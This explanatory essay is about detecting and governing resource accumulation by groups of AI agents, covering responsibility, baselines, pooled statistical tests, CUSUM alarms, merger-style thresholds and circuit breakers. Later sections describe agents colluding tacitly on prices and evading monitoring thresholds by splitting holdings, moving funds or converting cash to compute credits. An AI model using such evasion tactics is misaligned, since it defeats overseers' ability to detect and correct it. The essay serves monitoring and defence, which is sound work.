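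Nobody can rerun a past month on a live platform, because the customers, prices and rival agents can't be reset. The best available substitute may be to suspend or limit randomly chosen agents and see how the group's income changes. This measures what those agents contribute from then on, but not how much they contributed to what the group already holds.

### Gains that nobody intended

Knowing who contributed to a result doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Suppose the 400 accounts have 400 different operators, each of whom told an agent to earn a little extra money. The agents discover that they can get better prices by buying together, and within ten months they hold 77% of the money on the platform. Each operator has gained $40 a month. No operator wanted the agents to dominate the platform or had the information to predict that they would.

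In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. An operator in this example could argue strongly that they couldn't have foreseen it. That argument would be much weaker if the platform had told all 400 operators the combined total and they had left their agents running. Measuring a group's holdings can therefore change who is responsible for any harm that follows.

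In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort such cases by how much authority the operators share. When one organization runs every agent, as OpenAI did, it can stop them all and is the obvious one to hold responsible, whatever it intended. When several organizations use a shared platform with agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents, but the rules can assign someone to monitor the group's total gains. On the open internet, there may be nobody with that job. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents might gain abilities that none of the people or organizations they work for approved.

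Responsibility can be divided even for a single agent. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company's agent, where the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company might all bear some responsibility. Investigators who can link an agent to a legal identity have someone to question, but they still have to work out who is responsible.

Whether someone should return a gain is a separate question, which depends more on where the money went than on who planned the scheme that produced it. If the group had overcharged customers, a court might order an operator who had done nothing wrong to refund them, because the operator had no right to keep the money.

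### When does acting together make a group?

Under US securities law, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act treats two or more persons who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell shares as one person. If ten investors with 0.9% each act together, they have to report a combined 9%, even though each holds less than 5%.

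In 2023 guidance, the Securities and Exchange Commission said that investors can count as a group without an express agreement, and that informal or concerted action toward a common purpose can be enough. Investors who only exchange views about a company, or who happen to buy the same shares, don't become a group for that reason alone. The rule requires disclosure, but it doesn't make the combined holding illegal or divide the profit.

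This model is useful for measuring accumulation because it lets a regulator add up holdings without first proving that anyone did something wrong. If one operator runs all the agents, the group rule isn't necessary, since everything they hold for that operator already belongs to one person. The difficult cases involve agents with different operators.

Suppose agents from several companies exchange messages and agree to buy up a scarce product. They are clearly acting together, but AI agents aren't legal persons, and their operators may know nothing about the agreement. Applying a rule like section 13(d) would require deciding whether an agent's agreement counts as its operator's. If it did, operators would have a reason to watch what their agents agree to, but they would also be responsible for deals they had no practical way to predict.

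The agents in Anthropic's pricing game matched one another's prices without exchanging messages. US competition law generally doesn't treat parallel pricing as an agreement without more evidence. A test of concerted action might cover some of these cases if investigators could find a common purpose in the agents' written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't always reliably show why an agent acted.

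Copies of one model can also do the same thing without reacting to each other. If 400 copies independently decide to buy the same product, they push up its price as much as 400 conspirators would. A test for coordination would not cover these copies, because they are not coordinating. An analyst could tell the two cases apart with the kind of intervention used to measure influence.

A regulator worried about the effect on a market might want to know the combined holding of agents that run the same model, even if they have different operators. It could require a report whenever that holding exceeds a certain share of the market, and consider blame later. The rule would have to apply to one market at a time, because otherwise every popular model would trigger it. The operators couldn't prepare the report, since each sees only its own agents. The model's developer might be able to, at least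 for the copies it runs itself. It could also change how those copies behave, although it may have received none of the gain.

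## When is a measured rise a warning, and when is it noise or ordinary work?

A rule that requires reports of large combined holdings needs a line between ordinary holdings and worrying ones. A rise alone can't show where to draw that line, because agents need money, compute and access to do legitimate work, and successful businesses grow.

Even very fast growth can be ordinary. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), part of a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, counted public servers that give agents tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 34-fold. The number of public tools of every kind grew 36-fold over the same period, so much of the rise in payment servers probably reflects the growth of agent tools in general. The two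 counts aren't quite comparable, because one is of servers and the other is of tools, and one server can offer many tools.

### Three baselines

To call part of a holding excessive, an analyst needs a baseline, the amount the group would hold if nothing unusual were happening. Suppose 40 agents run an online shop, and their combined balance grows from $20,000 to $50,000 in three months, after growing by $10,000 in each earlier quarter. They need $35,000 to cover the next stock order and a reserve. In a simulation, a well-run shop ends the same quarter with $60,000.

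| Baseline | Expected balance | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| What the task requires | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| What a reference path would reach | $60,000 | −$10,000 |
| The group's own past growth | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The task baseline is closest to the definition of power-seeking, but as with Vending-Bench, it depends on the agents' instructions and on how large a reserve the job justifies. Reserves that are reasonable for each agent can add up to far more than the group needs. If 400 agents each keep $50 for emergencies, together they hold $20,000, although they are unlikely to have 400 emergencies at once.

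A reference path, like the planner's in the energy-commons study, can show whether the group could have done its job with less. But the result depends on the reference agent's goal. A reference agent that maximizes profit will also accumulate money, so a group can build up a large balance and still fall below the baseline. Reference paths also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a market with a handful of others, but six months later may be competing with dozens for scarce slots.

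The group's own past is the easiest baseline to obtain. Reid and colleagues recommend an internal baseline for detecting changes in an agent's behavior because it doesn't depend on the surrounding market staying the same. However, comparing a group with its own past can't distinguish a good business from a grab for resources, and it misses a group that has always accumulated them. In the earlier example, the 400 linked agents gained $16,000 every month, so no month looked unusual compared with the one before. An analyst who keeps updating the baseline will come to treat the accumulation as normal.

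A practical approach would be to compare the group with its own past to detect a change, then check whether its task required that change.

### Why pooling helps, and what limits it

Suppose each of *N* agents gains a small amount δ per day above its baseline, and its daily result varies at random with standard deviation σ. After *T* days, the extra gain (the drift) adds up to δT, but the noise grows only to σ√T because good and bad days partly cancel out. One agent's signal, measured in standard deviations, is therefore δ√T/σ.

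For the whole group, the drift adds up to NδT. If the correlation between any two agents' daily results is ρ, the variance of the group's daily total is Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Each agent contributes its own variance, and each pair contributes an extra amount if its members tend to have good days together. Dividing the group's drift by its standard deviation over *T* days gives

signal = (δ√T/σ) × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

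Suppose the drift is $1 a day and the daily noise is $20, so δ = 0.05σ. The table shows the result after 30 days and the chance that the gain would trigger an alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline.

| What the analyst checks | Drift | Noise (standard deviation) | Signal | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $30 | $110 | 0.27 | 0.3% |
| 400 agents, ρ = 0 | $12,000 | $2,200 | 5.5 | 99% |
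| 400 agents, ρ = 0.01 | $12,000 | $4,900 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 400 agents, ρ = 0.05 | $12,000 | $10,000 | 1.2 | 4% |

Pooling finds a drift that separate checks would almost certainly miss. If the analyst checked all 400 agents individually, the drift would raise the expected number of alarms only from about 0.5 to 1.3.

But even a small correlation between agents removes most of the benefit. At ρ = 0.05, 400 agents provide only as much information as 19 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that number above 20. The analyst has to wait longer instead, about six months for the signal to reach three standard deviations.

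Correlation comes from shared shocks, such as a holiday, a supplier's price change or a model update. Instances of one model may well share more of these shocks, since they often respond to the same situation in the same way. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments, no organization deploying agents can verify how many others rely on the same model. The analyst would have to estimate ρ from past results. If the analyst assumed that ρ was 0 when it was really 0.05, a daily alarm set at three standard deviations would go off falsely about one day in four.

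One remedy is to compare the group with similar agents outside it. Suppose the platform has 600 other agents that are subject to the same shocks but have no drift. Subtracting their average gain from the group's removes the shared part of the noise and raises the signal at ρ = 0.05 from 1.2 to 4.4. This works only if the shocks affect both sets equally. If the group's agents all use one model and the others don't, a model update will still look like drift. And if the group takes money from the other 600, their losses will make its gain look larger than it was.

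### Checking every day

Waiting 30 days gives a group time to accumulate resources or influence, but daily checks make false alarms from noise more likely. Sequential detection methods address this tradeoff by combining evidence as it arrives. A common one is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring industrial production.

Each day, the analyst measures how far the group's gain is above its baseline, in standard deviations. The analyst subtracts a small allowance *k* and adds the result to a running score, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative:

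Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's reading. With an allowance of 0.5, readings of 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 1.9 produce scores of 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.5. An alarm goes off when the score passes a chosen level. The effect of an isolated high reading soon fades, but a run of readings slightly above the allowance adds up.

In the example with 400 agents, the drift raises the daily reading by 1 standard deviation if ρ = 0, but only by 0.22 standard deviations if ρ = 0.05. The table gives approximate averages, assuming that noise is independent from day to day.

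| Alarm rule | Days between false alarms | Delay if ρ = 0 | Delay if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day above 3 standard deviations | 740 | 44 days | 370 days |
| CUSUM score above 4 | 340 | 8 days | 91 days |
| CUSUM score above 5 | 940 | 10 days | 175 days |

With an alarm level of 5, CUSUM produces fewer false alarms than the one-day rule and detects drift in the independent group more than four times as fast. Lowering the level to 4 causes almost three times as many false alarms. It speeds up detection by only two days, or about $800 of drift, when the agents are independent, but by 84 days, or about $34,000, when they are correlated.

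Reducing the allowance to 0.11 and raising the alarm level to 10 shortens the correlated group's delay from 91 days to 64 while keeping false alarms about 340 days apart. But the analyst has to choose these settings before knowing how fast the group will grow.

### Testing many possible groups

If monitoring one group gives a false alarm every 340 days, a platform that monitors 100 independent groups would have one about every three or four days.

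The problem gets much worse if the analyst doesn't know which agents belong together and has to test every pair. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one ordinary pair in 1,000 will produce about 500 false alarms. The analyst could use a stricter test, but keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1% requires a threshold of about 5.5 standard deviations. The independent group of 400 averages 5.5, so it would exceed that threshold only about half the time.

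Choosing the group by its gains is worse still. Suppose none of the 1,000 agents has any drift, and the analyst picks the 400 that gained the most in 30 days. With independent daily noise of $20 per agent, those 400 would gain about $42,000 in total by luck alone, more than three times the real drift in the earlier example. A test that doesn't correct for this selection would put the gain at about 19 standard deviations.

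To avoid this, the analyst can define groups by evidence other than gains, such as a common funder or a shared message channel. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the agents from one month's gains and test them on the next month's, since only a real drift would carry over.

### A line set by convention

Competition authorities have decades of experience with numerical thresholds. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption with other evidence. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that both agencies' new leaders decided in February 2025 to keep these guidelines, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) finds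 that they still shape merger reviews.

The agencies used thresholds of 1,800 and 100 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised them to 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They returned to the old levels in 2023. If two firms merge in a market of six equal firms, the HHI rises from 1,667 to 2,222. That merger would have triggered the presumption in 2009 and 2024 but not in 2011, though its effect on the market would have been the same each time.

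The Department of Justice says the return to the 1,800-point threshold reflects experience and evidence since 2010, but the guideline doesn't set out that evidence. The guideline takes its 30% figure from a 1963 Supreme Court decision in which the judges said they weren't trying to specify the smallest dangerous share. The agencies have reasons to worry about concentration, but a market doesn't change abruptly at 1,800 points. The threshold is a convention that companies can use to judge when to expect closer examination.

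An analyst could borrow the merger rule's idea of measuring the increase in the HHI. Treating many small linked accounts as one holder raises the HHI by almost the square of their combined percentage share, so a group with a little over 10% of a market would add more than 100 points. But the merger rule is about firms combining, so applying it literally would miss a group that was already under common control and grew through sales.

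The United States also has a separate threshold for reporting mergers. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Announces Revised HSR Act Thresholds and Increased Filing Fees* (2026), companies may have to notify the government of deals worth more than $133.9 million. The threshold was originally $50 million, and the FTC adjusts it every year in line with the size of the economy. A threshold for agents would probably need similar adjustments, because a fixed limit on payments that flags almost nobody one year could flag thousands of ordinary businesses the next.

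### What happens once a line matters

Once a measure affects operators, they have a reason to change what it records. When public rankings rewarded high payment counts, some operators manufactured payments. If a high balance led to an investigation, operators would have a reason to lower the balance recorded.

A holding could be split among accounts, moved to another platform before the measurement date, or relabeled as customers' money. An operator could also buy $50,000 of computing credits, which would lower its agents' cash balance without reducing what the agents could do.

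Something similar seems to be happening with mergers. The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* describes AI companies trying alternatives to ordinary acquisitions, such as hiring a company's staff or licensing its technology. McDermott's *US M&A activity* reports that the agencies are interested in new rules for deals that "may be structured to avoid" reporting. A company can have other reasons for such a deal, so the deal's structure alone doesn't prove evasion.

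Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing their transactions. They propose changing the measures and hiding the exact conditions that trigger intervention, as financial auditors do. This would make evasion harder, but honest operators would find it harder to comply or challenge a decision. A platform could compromise by publishing what counts as a holding and when operators must report it, while keeping the dates and methods of its checks secret.

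Analysts can also look for signs of evasion. If far more accounts hold $9,900 than $10,100 after a platform introduces a $10,000 threshold, some operators are probably keeping their balances below it. An analyst should then check whether those accounts share a funder, and should count their computing credits and loans as well as their cash.

### Proposed indicators for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose an agent economy with "circuit breakers", automatic rules that slow or stop activity, like those stock exchanges use during a crash. A breaker might respond to a sudden rise in transactions, or to one collective taking an unusual share of resources. It could start by raising fees or limiting particular agents, and go as far as pausing all nonessential activity. Their plan requires every agent to have an identity linked to its legal owner, so it assumes that much of the attribution problem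 is already solved.

*How are AI agents used?* proposes indicators for regulators who watch payment systems. Reid and colleagues suggest limits that an organization could apply to its own agents.

| Source | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Speed of transactions, control of resources, creation of new agents and tools |
| *How are AI agents used?* | Agents' share of all transactions, concentration in one market or period, correlation, signs of stress in payment systems |
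| Reid and colleagues | Total resource use, rate of actions, frequency of tool use |

None of the three gives a numerical threshold. Reid and colleagues say setting one is difficult, and *How are AI agents used?* leaves open what concentration of agents' transfers would make a chain of failures likely. It is also unclear who would do the monitoring on the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that no platform sits between all the participants, and that methods for combining partial records from several organizations are at an early stage.

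Measures of money and transactions don't capture every kind of power, because a group of agents could be influential while holding almost no resources. Darius and colleagues identify a risk that a few agents could control a much larger population through communication, and suggest monitoring the conditions that make this possible.

### What could justify a number?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of influence alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Someone who predicts either also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. A warning threshold for agents could guard against a lesser harm, such as overcharging, but it would still need evidence that harm becomes more likely or harder to reverse as the measure rises.

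Experimenters could look for evidence of where to set a warning threshold by simulating a market many times and varying the share of goods that a linked group of agents controls from 10% to 80%. In each run, they would record what customers pay and whether the platform can suspend the group without stopping trade. If prices jump or suspending the group starts to halt trade once its share passes 40%, that would support a threshold somewhat below 40%, at least for similar markets. If both change gradually, the experiment wouldn't identify a clear threshold, and a regulator would have to choose one by weighing the harms of setting it too low or too high.

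Those costs depend on what the platform does when a group crosses the threshold. Suppose a review costs $500 and would prevent $50,000 of harm if the group turned out to be dangerous. The review is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%. Now suppose freezing the group's accounts would prevent the same harm but cost the operator $20,000 if the group was harmless. The freeze is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 29%. A platform could therefore reasonably set a low threshold for asking questions and a much higher one for stopping agents.
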